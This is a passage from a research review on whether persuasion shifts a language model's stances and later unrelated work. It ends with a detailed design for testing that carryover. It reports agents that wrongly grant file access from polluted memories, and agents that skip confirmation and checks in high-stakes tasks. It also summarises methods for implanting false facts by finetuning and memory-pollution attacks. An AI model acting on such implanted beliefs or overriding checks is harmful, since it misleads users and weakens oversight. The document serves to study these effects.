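Gemma was less likely to change answers it was more confident in, but confidence had much less effect than it should have. On a question with two answers, an adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. Yet Gemma usually changed its answer when such an adviser disagreed, unless its confidence was above 77 percent.

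These figures come from runs that hid the first answer. Across all levels of accuracy, opposing advice changed 85 percent of hidden answers but only 39 percent of visible ones. In an easier task, where the model had to say which of two numbers was even, the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model then changed the displayed answer 75 percent of the time, so it wasn't simply copying what it saw. A stance that a model has already written down is thus somewhat harder to change when it is in the context, much as people hold an attitude more firmly after stating it several times.

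*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence reflects more than the probabilities of the words in its answer, and that the model forms a representation of confidence while answering, before anyone asks for a rating. But the gap between stated confidence and confidence calculated from probabilities may be only weakly related to persuasion. In *Confident but Conflicted*, Qi and Lerman (2026) compared the two on 12 health claims. The gap correlated with their measure of persuasion at only .18 in Qwen3.5 9B and .04 in Llama 3.3 70B.

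### Resistance to argument

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, developed a test of resistance called DuET-PD and ran it on nine models. Each model first answered multiple-choice questions about professional knowledge and about safety. It then received three messages arguing for a wrong answer if it had been right, or for the right answer if it had been wrong. After each message, the researchers asked the question again and left that exchange out of the conversation so that the model's answer could not influence its next one.

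| Answers changed after three messages | From right to wrong | From wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, knowledge | 51% | 85% |
| GPT-4o, safety | 12% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 97% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 94% | 72% |

In Tan and colleagues' study, GPT-4o kept 49 percent of its initially correct answers to knowledge questions, and its accuracy over all the questions fell from 56 to 27 percent. The paper describes the 27 percent as the share of cases in which the model kept its correct stance, but it is the model's final accuracy. The first message usually had the largest effect on both the model's answers and its confidence, measured as the probability of the chosen option.

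Resistance to persuasion is useful only if a model resists bad arguments more than good ones. On knowledge questions, GPT-4o was 34 percentage points more likely to accept a correction than a falsehood, while Llama accepted nearly everything. Comparing corrections with falsehoods is imperfect, because corrections apply to questions the model got wrong, and it was probably less sure about those.

High resistance can also come from a habit of rejecting challenges. Tan and colleagues trained Llama with examples that rewarded it for rejecting misleading messages. On safety questions, it then gave up less than 1 percent of its right answers, but it also accepted only about 1 percent of corrections. When the training examples also included accepting good corrections, it gave up 14 percent of its right answers and corrected 70 percent of its wrong ones.

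Even a short description of a model's character can change how easily it is misled. In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of one agent different personalities and had them read misleading posts that other users appeared to endorse. The posts misled the "bold" agent in 61 percent of cases and the "skeptical" one in 17 percent, although both ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. A measurement of resistance therefore applies to a model together with its instructions.

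All nine models in DuET-PD date from 2024 or earlier. According to research cited in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), larger models and models that reason before answering are harder to persuade, so these percentages probably overstate how easily current leading models are persuaded.

### Facts trained into the weights

Impact is the part of attitude strength that matters most for carryover. To measure it, a researcher needs a task in which a belief would affect what the model does, but the model is never asked to state that belief.

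In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built such tasks around false facts they had implanted in Llama 3.3 70B. One of these facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate the bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The 24 facts ranged from plausible news events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

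The researchers compared three ways of implanting a fact. The first was a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. For each fact, they used the most effective of 20 versions. The second was mechanistic editing, which changes selected weights to alter a particular association. The third was synthetic document finetuning, which trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that took the fact for granted.

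They then tested how well each implanted false fact withstood challenge. They told the model to reason from first principles, asked it to find the error in a passage stating the false fact, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the fact for four turns. They also used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. They trained a standard probe on ordinary facts. On a smaller Llama model, they also used a stricter probe, trained to detect any difference between the implanted falsehoods and truths.

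| Method | Used in related tasks | Survived challenges | Looked true to the standard probe | Looked true to the stricter probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Mostly | Often not | Mostly | No |
| Mechanistic editing | Rarely | No | Rarely | No |
| Synthetic documents | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Only the most plausible facts |

None of the methods reliably implanted the most blatant falsehoods. For less blatant ones, training on documents produced something close to a strong belief. In a different model, Qwen3 32B, more time to reason had almost no effect on facts implanted this way.

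The result for system prompts is more relevant here, because a stance from a conversation also exists only in the context. A prompted fact guided related work about as well as a trained one but was much easier to dislodge, so impact alone is a poor sign of strength. However, some of the challenges put prompted facts at an unfair disadvantage. A system prompt is an instruction, so a model told to ignore what it was taught could drop the claim just because it is following the later instruction. A trained fact leaves no text in the context for the model to disregard.

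A stance that a model has reached through argument might hold up somewhat better than a prompted fact, because the context also contains the model's own concessions. Kumaran and colleagues found that models are less likely to change an earlier answer when it is visible to them. Slocum and colleagues didn't test this. They studied facts, and they acknowledge that beliefs about what is right or good may work differently.

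Their tasks were all related to the implanted fact, so success on them isn't carryover. But training on a claim can affect unrelated output, at least by making the model mention the claim. The trained model tended to bring up the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions unless the researchers mixed the invented documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and marked the invented ones with a tag.

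### Do models have two routes?

Models respond to cues about a source when they have little other information. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two equally plausible facts about an invented person or thing and attributed them to different sources. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and both to individuals and social media users. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference.

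The form of a document can be an even stronger cue. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026), research agents adopted false conclusions 61 percent of the time when the source had high authority and 46 percent when it had low authority. The rate was 61 percent when the document was presented as an academic paper and 38 percent when it was presented as a social media post.

There is less evidence that models respond to the quality of an argument. In DuET-PD, just repeating the wrong answer changed 32 percent of the right answers given by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Adding evidence raised this to 41 percent, and citing an authority to 40. Among the seven smaller open models, repetition changed 76 percent and adding evidence changed 74. Geng and colleagues found that information shifted Claude Sonnet 4's stated positions more often than cues from prominent people did (27 against 15 percent), but shifted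 DeepSeek V3.1's less often (38 against 42). Averaged over their four models, information and cues from prominent people changed behavior about equally often.

Qi and Lerman crossed the two factors. Each of four models rated a health claim from 1 to 7, then read an opposing claim with one of four sources, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and one of four kinds of evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomized trial. That gives 16 combinations, which is the right design for separating source from evidence. Unfortunately, their main score makes the results hard to interpret:

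score = shift toward the opposing claim / (source level × evidence level)

A two-point shift scores 2 when a Reddit user cites a pilot study and 0.125 when the World Health Organization cites a large trial. A model that shifted two points after every message would seem 16 times as responsive to the weakest message as to the strongest, and its average score would be 0.54. Grok-3 may have shifted about two points every time on the claims about fasting, the ketogenic diet and daily steps. It scored between 0.54 and 0.57 on them, and a more authoritative source never produced a larger shift when the evidence was weak.

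The unadjusted shifts are more informative. On clearly false claims, such as that vaccines cause autism, all four models moved further when the source was more authoritative, and they moved by one to two points when it was the World Health Organization. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a careful reader should take some notice if that organization announced such a finding.

None of these results shows that language models have two routes to persuasion. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that arguments gain influence and cues lose it as people think harder, so a test also has to vary the amount of thinking. Qi and Lerman kept Qwen's reasoning mode off throughout, though they could have run the same 16 messages with it on and off. No published experiment seems to have varied source, evidence and reasoning together. The existing results fit Kruglanski and Thompson's single-route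 account just as well, since a language model receives both the source and the argument as text.

### Delay without time

Further turns of conversation could stand in for a delay, as could distracting material such as the eight unrelated questions that Jeong and colleagues asked between persuasion and their last measure of opinion.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) gives one account of how such text weakens an earlier passage. A model produces each new word by attending to the words before it, giving some more weight than others. A prompt's share of this attention shrinks as 1/*t*, where *t* is the length of the text after it. Each halving therefore takes twice as much text as the one before, unlike decay with a fixed half-life. The share halves between 1,000 and 2,000 words, again by 4,000, and again by 8,000.

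In a test on Pythia-160m, a very small model, boosting attention to the prompt slowed the forgetting. Boosting attention to the first words written after the prompt also slowed it, because the prompt had already influenced those words. An argument may keep influencing a model through the replies the model has already produced, even when the model gives little attention to the argument itself. But a small model continuing a passage is very different from a current agent, and the share of attention an argument receives doesn't measure how much it persuades.

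An earlier statement can also keep influencing a model's output after a later one replaces it. *Lost with a Map* (2026) gave models a value, updated it later in the conversation, and then blocked access to the original mention to measure its effect. Four turns after the update, the original mention still shifted the output toward the old value.

Continuing to persuade a model over more turns increases the amount of persuasion, so those turns shouldn't be counted as delay. When Geng and colleagues varied the number of persuasive rounds from two to ten, stated positions shifted early and then leveled off, while behavior kept changing. A test that stopped after two rounds could have found a new stance with little change in behavior because there had been too little persuasion.

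### When memory drops the source

A sleeper effect requires the reason for distrusting a message to lose influence faster than the message does. This is unlikely while both remain in the model's context. It becomes possible when software summarizes a long conversation or saves notes for later conversations, because the summary or notes may keep the claim but leave out its source.

Memory software makes this kind of error. In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that agents confuse sources when their memories are stored as plain text. In *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), roughly a fifth of the notes agents saved lacked adequate support in the earlier conversation.

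*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) came closest to testing for a sleeper effect. A conversation contained a casual remark that a user had mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator. Two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, recorded as fact that Alice was an administrator, while a third system stored the remark word for word. An agent then used the memory to decide whether to grant requests from Alice, who was actually allowed only to view files.

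| Requests wrongly granted | Remark stored word for word | Remark rewritten by mem0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 72% |
| Four other models | 72% | 72% |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pattern resembles an absolute sleeper effect. The remark had no influence in its original form but a strong influence once the memory had removed the signs of doubt. The other four models never discounted the remark, so there was no discounting for the memory to reverse.

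Kwon also tested the source and the wording separately. Most models granted as many requests when the note said that "a user states" Alice was an administrator as when it gave no source. Adding "probably" to the claim cut wrongful grants from 81 percent to zero in the two Claude models and to between 24 and 40 percent in the other three. In these tests, then, the lost hedge was the main cause of wrongful grants. Attributing the claim to a known liar, rather than an anonymous user, might still have reduced them as much as adding "probably" did.

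The experiment compared different versions of a note in separate runs, and the claim was a factual one about Alice's access. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, followed misleading posts from one session into the next. Their agents saved the content in up to 91 percent of cases, and it misled them in a fresh session in up to 76 percent. But those posts looked credible from the start, so their influence persisted rather than rising after a delay. Nobody seems to have published the full test, in which a model rejects a message because of its source, a memory then drops the source, and the message gains influence in a later session.

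A saved memory can lose the record of where it applies, as well as where it came from. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users asked agents to skip confirmation during minor coding chores. With that request in memory, the agents later skipped confirmation and checks in simulated high-stakes tasks, including some from everyday life. The six models included GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable, so the problem is not limited to old or small models. The memory held a preference about how to work, not a stance on an issue, but a stance saved in the same way could also affect later tasks.

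## How should a test of carryover in a language model be built?

Suppose a researcher persuades a language model that governments should set stricter rules for online privacy, then asks it to research the best way to insulate an attic. Carryover occurs if the new stance changes how the model does that research. Jeong and colleagues ran tests of this kind, with online privacy as one of their five issues and an unrelated research task after the conversation. Their results were hard to interpret, mainly because the neutral conversation affected the agents' work about as much as the arguments did. A new test can still put a conversation before an unrelated task, and take most of its other features from research on people.

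### Choosing the outcomes first

Insulation has nothing to do with privacy, so the researcher needs a reason to expect any effect. Research on human values suggests one, because a change can spread to other acts that serve the same value. The case for stricter privacy rules rests partly on distrust of companies, so a model that has accepted it might also rely less on companies that sell insulation. The researcher therefore predicts that the model will take less of its evidence from sellers' websites, and records this prediction, including its direction, before the first run. Otherwise almost any difference could count as carryover, including the changes in speed that Jeong and colleagues found, which went in opposite directions in research and coding.

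A pilot study can help a researcher choose the direction. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared ways of forecasting how training one tendency into a model affects its other tendencies. For one training method, the effects of the same training on other models gave the best forecast, with a correlation of .63. Instructing the same model to show the tendency gave a forecast almost as good, at .52. A researcher could therefore instruct the model to favor stricter privacy rules in a few runs and see which parts of the research change. Such a pilot can mislead, because following an instruction differs from accepting an argument, and the two had opposite effects on searching in Jeong and colleagues' study.

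Human attitudes predict behavior best when the two match closely, so the test should also include tasks closer to the argument.

| Distance from the argument | Task | Prediction after arguments for stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | Choose visitor-tracking software for a website | Picks the product that collects less data |
| Related topic | Advise a town on rules for home-repair firms | Recommends stricter rules |
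| Unrelated, possible shared value | Research attic insulation | Relies less on sellers |
| Unrelated, no shared value | Correct a program that sorts numbers | No difference |

The researcher gives each task to a separate copy of the conversation so no task can affect another. Effects should shrink from the top of the table to the bottom. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found that earlier turns had less influence on a model's later internal states when a conversation moved between inconsistent topics. The software choice resembles the tool choices in Geng and colleagues' study. If it doesn't change, there is little reason to expect a change in the insulation research. The sorting program should reveal general effects, such as a model working more carefully because the conversation looks like a test.

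Whether the model opens a particular sales page depends a good deal on chance, so the main outcome should be an index of several acts, like the one Weigel and Newman used for environmental behavior. The index could combine five measures: the share of sellers' pages among the pages the model opens, their share among the pages it cites, how many sales claims it checks elsewhere, whether it warns about sales pressure, and whether it recommends an independent survey. If the average correlation between these measures is .20, a shift of 0.09 standard deviations in each shifts the index by 0.15 standard deviations.

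The other outcomes are secondary. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) recommends naming one or a few main comparisons in advance and labeling the rest as exploratory, because runs are so cheap that researchers can easily test dozens of things. With 20 independent outcomes and no real effects, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will be significant at the 5 percent level.

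### Four groups and a delay

The researcher assigns each run at random to one of four groups:

1. A user argues for stricter privacy rules over ten turns.
2. A user argues against them at the same length.
3. A user discusses how privacy laws differ between countries and recommends nothing.
4. There is no conversation.

Comparing the first two groups separates the effect of the side argued from the general effect of an argument, as with the commuters who read arguments for and against the buses. The third group controls for the length and subject of the conversation, and the fourth shows whether the neutral conversation changes the model's work.

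A neutral conversation should match the others in number of turns, length and what the user asks the model to do. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) matched word counts exactly by replacing models' earlier replies with neutral text of the same length. Matching the number of tokens, the pieces of text a model processes, would be stricter.

Some neutral conversations have almost no aftereffect. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (2026) measured how much influence remained after a reset when users had pressed models to accept a wrong answer. The remaining influence was 0.303 after the pressure, but −0.007 after the same number of turns of neutral reminders to be factual. Those reminders suited the question that followed, unlike the cookie recipe in Jeong and colleagues' study.

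Researchers should not ask for the model's opinion before presenting the arguments, because asking first can change the arguments' effect, which Solomon's four-group design tests for. An earlier measurement is useful with people because they start with different opinions, but every run of a model starts in the same state, so runs with no conversation can provide the baseline.

The next step is to add a delay, using text in place of time. In every group, the researcher could put 500 words of unrelated questions and answers before the task in half the runs and 20,000 words in the other half. If the effect appears only after the shorter text, it is unlikely to matter in long working sessions.

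### Asking a copy for the stance

After the filler, the researcher copies the conversation, asks the model for its stance in the copy, and gives it the task in the original. This keeps the stance question from influencing the research. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) already used a copy after each turn to ask a model which target it had chosen, and *BayesBench* (2026) took similar readings while a user gradually described a personal dispute.

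The form of the question also matters. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026), researchers asked copies of a persuaded model yes-or-no questions and calculated how strongly the copies favored each answer. In 83 percent of the readings, the result was close to a certain yes or no. Such questions can easily miss a moderate change of stance. Asking several differently worded questions, each answered with a rating from 0 to 100, would probably detect one better.

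Some commercial products don't let users copy a conversation. The researcher then has to set aside a separate group of runs for the stance question alone, as a study of people would require.

### How many runs?

Suppose the arguments move the model's stance by a *d* of 0.5, about what the successful health experiments achieved with people's attitudes. Suppose also that each standard deviation of stance moves the research index by 0.3 standard deviations. The expected effect on the research is then 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.15. To compare one persuaded group with the neutral group, the researcher needs

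runs per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5 percent significance level and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. With a *d* of 0.15, the test needs 15.68 / 0.0225, or about 700, runs in each group.

The figure of 0.3 is optimistic because it is roughly the correlation between people's attitudes and their behavior on the same subject, while carryover concerns behavior on a different subject. If a change of one standard deviation in stance moves the research by only 0.1 standard deviations, the expected effect is 0.05 and each group needs about 6,300 runs.

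Comparing the two persuaded groups with each other takes fewer runs. If the arguments against stricter rules move the stance by 0.5 in the other direction, the groups differ by 1.0 in stance and 0.30 in behavior, and 175 runs per group are enough. But both sets of arguments have to work, and a model that already favors strict rules may have little room to move further.

Testing only one of the index's five acts, with an expected shift of 0.09, would take about 1,900 runs per group, compared with 700 for the full index.

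*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) asks researchers to justify their number of repetitions, for example with a power calculation. By such a calculation, Jeong and colleagues' 150 neutral and 750 persuasive web runs gave them only about a 39 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 on any one measure.

Researchers should also use a pilot to find out how large a standard deviation is in the units of the behavior they measure. The number of searches in Jeong and colleagues' web runs had a standard deviation of about 4, so an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be about 0.6 searches per run.

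### Why 700 runs are not 700 participants

When 700 people read a leaflet, each brings a different history to it, and their average is evidence about people who weren't in the study. The 700 runs, however, all come from one model. Lin (2025) explains in *From Prompts to Constructs* that runs from fresh contexts may be independent samples of what that model produces, but that treating them as independent participants overstates the evidence. Another thousand runs would give a more precise answer about this model, this argument and this task, but no evidence about other models or about whether an argument over school uniforms affects research on train fares.

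A calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that, across all possible pairs of an argument and an unrelated task, the true effect averages 0.15 but varies with a standard deviation of 0.15. About one pair in six then has no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. For the average over all such pairs,

standard error = √(0.15² / number of pairs + 2 / runs per group)

The table divides the same 700 runs per group among different numbers of pairs.

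| Pairs of topic and task | Runs per group for each pair | Standard error for these pairs only | Standard error for pairs in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 0.053 | 0.159 |
| 10 | 70 | 0.053 | 0.071 |
| 35 | 20 | 0.053 | 0.059 |
| 70 | 10 | 0.053 | 0.056 |

With only one pair of topic and task, the uncertainty about pairs in general is larger than the effect itself. The researcher wouldn't know this, because a single pair can't show how much pairs differ. With 35 pairs, about 900 runs per group would restore the 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.15. Each pair needs its own topic and task. If the researcher made the 35 pairs by combining seven topics with five tasks, one unusual topic would affect five pairs.

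Jeong and colleagues ran each task 210 times and, because of the cost, used only five tasks of each kind. For about the same money, they could have run 50 tasks of each kind 21 times each, which would have given much better evidence about whether their pattern holds across tasks.

The same problem affects ordinary benchmarks. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, about 80 percent of the problems had the same result all five times. A model's 495 runs therefore gave about as much information about its performance on new problems as 125 independent runs would, and unlimited repetition could have narrowed the confidence intervals by at most 23 percent. Less information should be lost in a test of carryover, because every group does the same tasks. Differences in difficulty then largely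 cancel out, leaving only differences in the size of the effect.

The wording of the arguments and instructions should vary too. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), repeating an identical question typically accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in a model's ratings across differently worded versions. The analysis should still group paraphrases of the same argument together. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the resulting outputs as one unit. For one of its measurements, counting every output separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

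To learn about models in general, the researcher has to repeat the whole test on several of them and report each result separately. Six independent models would all show an effect in the same direction by chance alone about 3 percent of the time. But models aren't fully independent, because developers train them on much of the same text. Six models from six developers are therefore better evidence than six from one developer, but weaker evidence than six fully independent models would be.

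### What each result would support

| | The research changed as predicted | The research did not change |
|---|---|---|
| **The stance changed** | Supports carryover, though something else in the conversation may have caused the change | Evidence against carryover large enough for the test to detect |
| **The stance did not change** | The conversation affected the work in some other way, or the stance question missed a change | The persuasion failed, so carryover remains untested |

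The top left cell suggests carryover but doesn't prove it, because the researcher randomized the conversation, not the stance. The arguments might have made the model wary of sellers just by repeating words such as "exploit" and "mislead". The researcher can test this by having a fifth group translate the same arguments, with no attempt to persuade the model. If the translation group's research changes as much as the persuaded group's while its stance stays the same, the wording is the more likely cause. Carryover becomes more plausible if the translation group's research doesn't change, the opposite arguments have the opposite effect, and the sorting program shows no difference.

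In the top right cell, the researcher has to check the confidence interval, since a nonsignificant result may only mean there were too few runs. With 700 runs per group and an estimated effect of zero, the interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.10. This range excludes the effect of 0.15 expected for this pair of topic and task, but not an effect of 0.05.

The bottom left cell resembles the health experiments in which behavior changed but intentions barely did. Geng and colleagues found a similar pattern when GPT-5 did its own research on political subjects. Its stated position changed in 1.7 percent of cases and its behavior in 9.9 percent, although ordinary variation between runs could account for much of this.

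The bottom right cell holds the least informative result, which is common in human research. It differs from the result in the cell above only on the stance question.

### How testing a model differs from testing people

| Feature of the test | People | Language models | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment and a neutral control | Needed | Needed | Same |
| Outcomes and directions chosen in advance | Needed | Needed | Same |
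| Measuring again after a delay | Wait for weeks | Add text, or start a new session with saved memory | Same purpose, different method |
| Repeating a session exactly | Impossible | Possible with the right software | Easier |
| Memory of earlier sessions | Participants remember them | None, unless a memory feature is on | Easier |
| Measuring the stance | The question may affect the act | A copy can answer it | Easier |
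| The persuasive message during the task | Usually out of sight | Usually still in the context | Harder |
| Knowledge of published studies | Most participants have little | Training text contains many | Harder |
| The same subject next month | The same person | The provider may have changed the model | Harder |

A model can give different outputs to the same prompt even when its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choices, is set to zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a provider processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can slightly change the arithmetic and therefore the output. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab solved this for one open model and got 1,000 identical outputs, but the model's output per second fell by about 61.5 percent. *LLM-42* (2026) notes that such methods are still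 used mainly for debugging and verification.

A thousand identical runs would count as one observation, so exact repetition can't produce 700 observations. But it is useful for finding causes, because a researcher can change one sentence of the argument, rerun everything else exactly, and see where the research first diverges.

A person who reads a persuasive leaflet has usually put it away by the time she acts on it, but a model can still process every word of an argument in its context while it does a later task. Any effect on that task might therefore depend on the text still being there. To check, the researcher can delete the user's arguments from some copies of the conversation before the task, leaving only the model's final statement of its position. In other copies, the researcher can keep the arguments and replace the model's replies with neutral text. If the effect appears only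 in copies that keep the arguments, the model's own statement isn't enough to produce it.

Recent models also know a lot of social science. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) tested whether six of them, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, could identify a study's aim from its instructions, using a large set of studies that simulate social behavior with language models. The models identified the aim 65 percent of the time. Earlier models did so 51 percent of the time, but on a smaller set of studies, so the increase may not be entirely due to better models. The test of carryover needs the same check, with fresh runs reading the transcripts and guessing what the researcher expects to find.

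The hardest problem to control is a change in the model itself. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes between a provider delivering the same model differently and replacing it with another, both under an unchanged name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed.

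Even a dated version name may not be enough to identify the model being tested. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect averaging 1.18 over eight runs with a dated version of GPT-4o in May 2026. In June, the same procedure gave exactly zero in all eight runs. The paper attributes this to an unannounced update, but an undetected fault in the testing software could also produce eight exact zeros.

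If the researcher ran all the neutral conversations in May and all the persuasive ones in June, a model update between them would look like carryover. Running the four groups in random order over the same days prevents this, because any update affects all the groups alike. Each day, a few identical runs without a prior conversation would show when the model has changed. The researcher should also include at least one open model and keep a copy of its weights, so that others can check the result years later.
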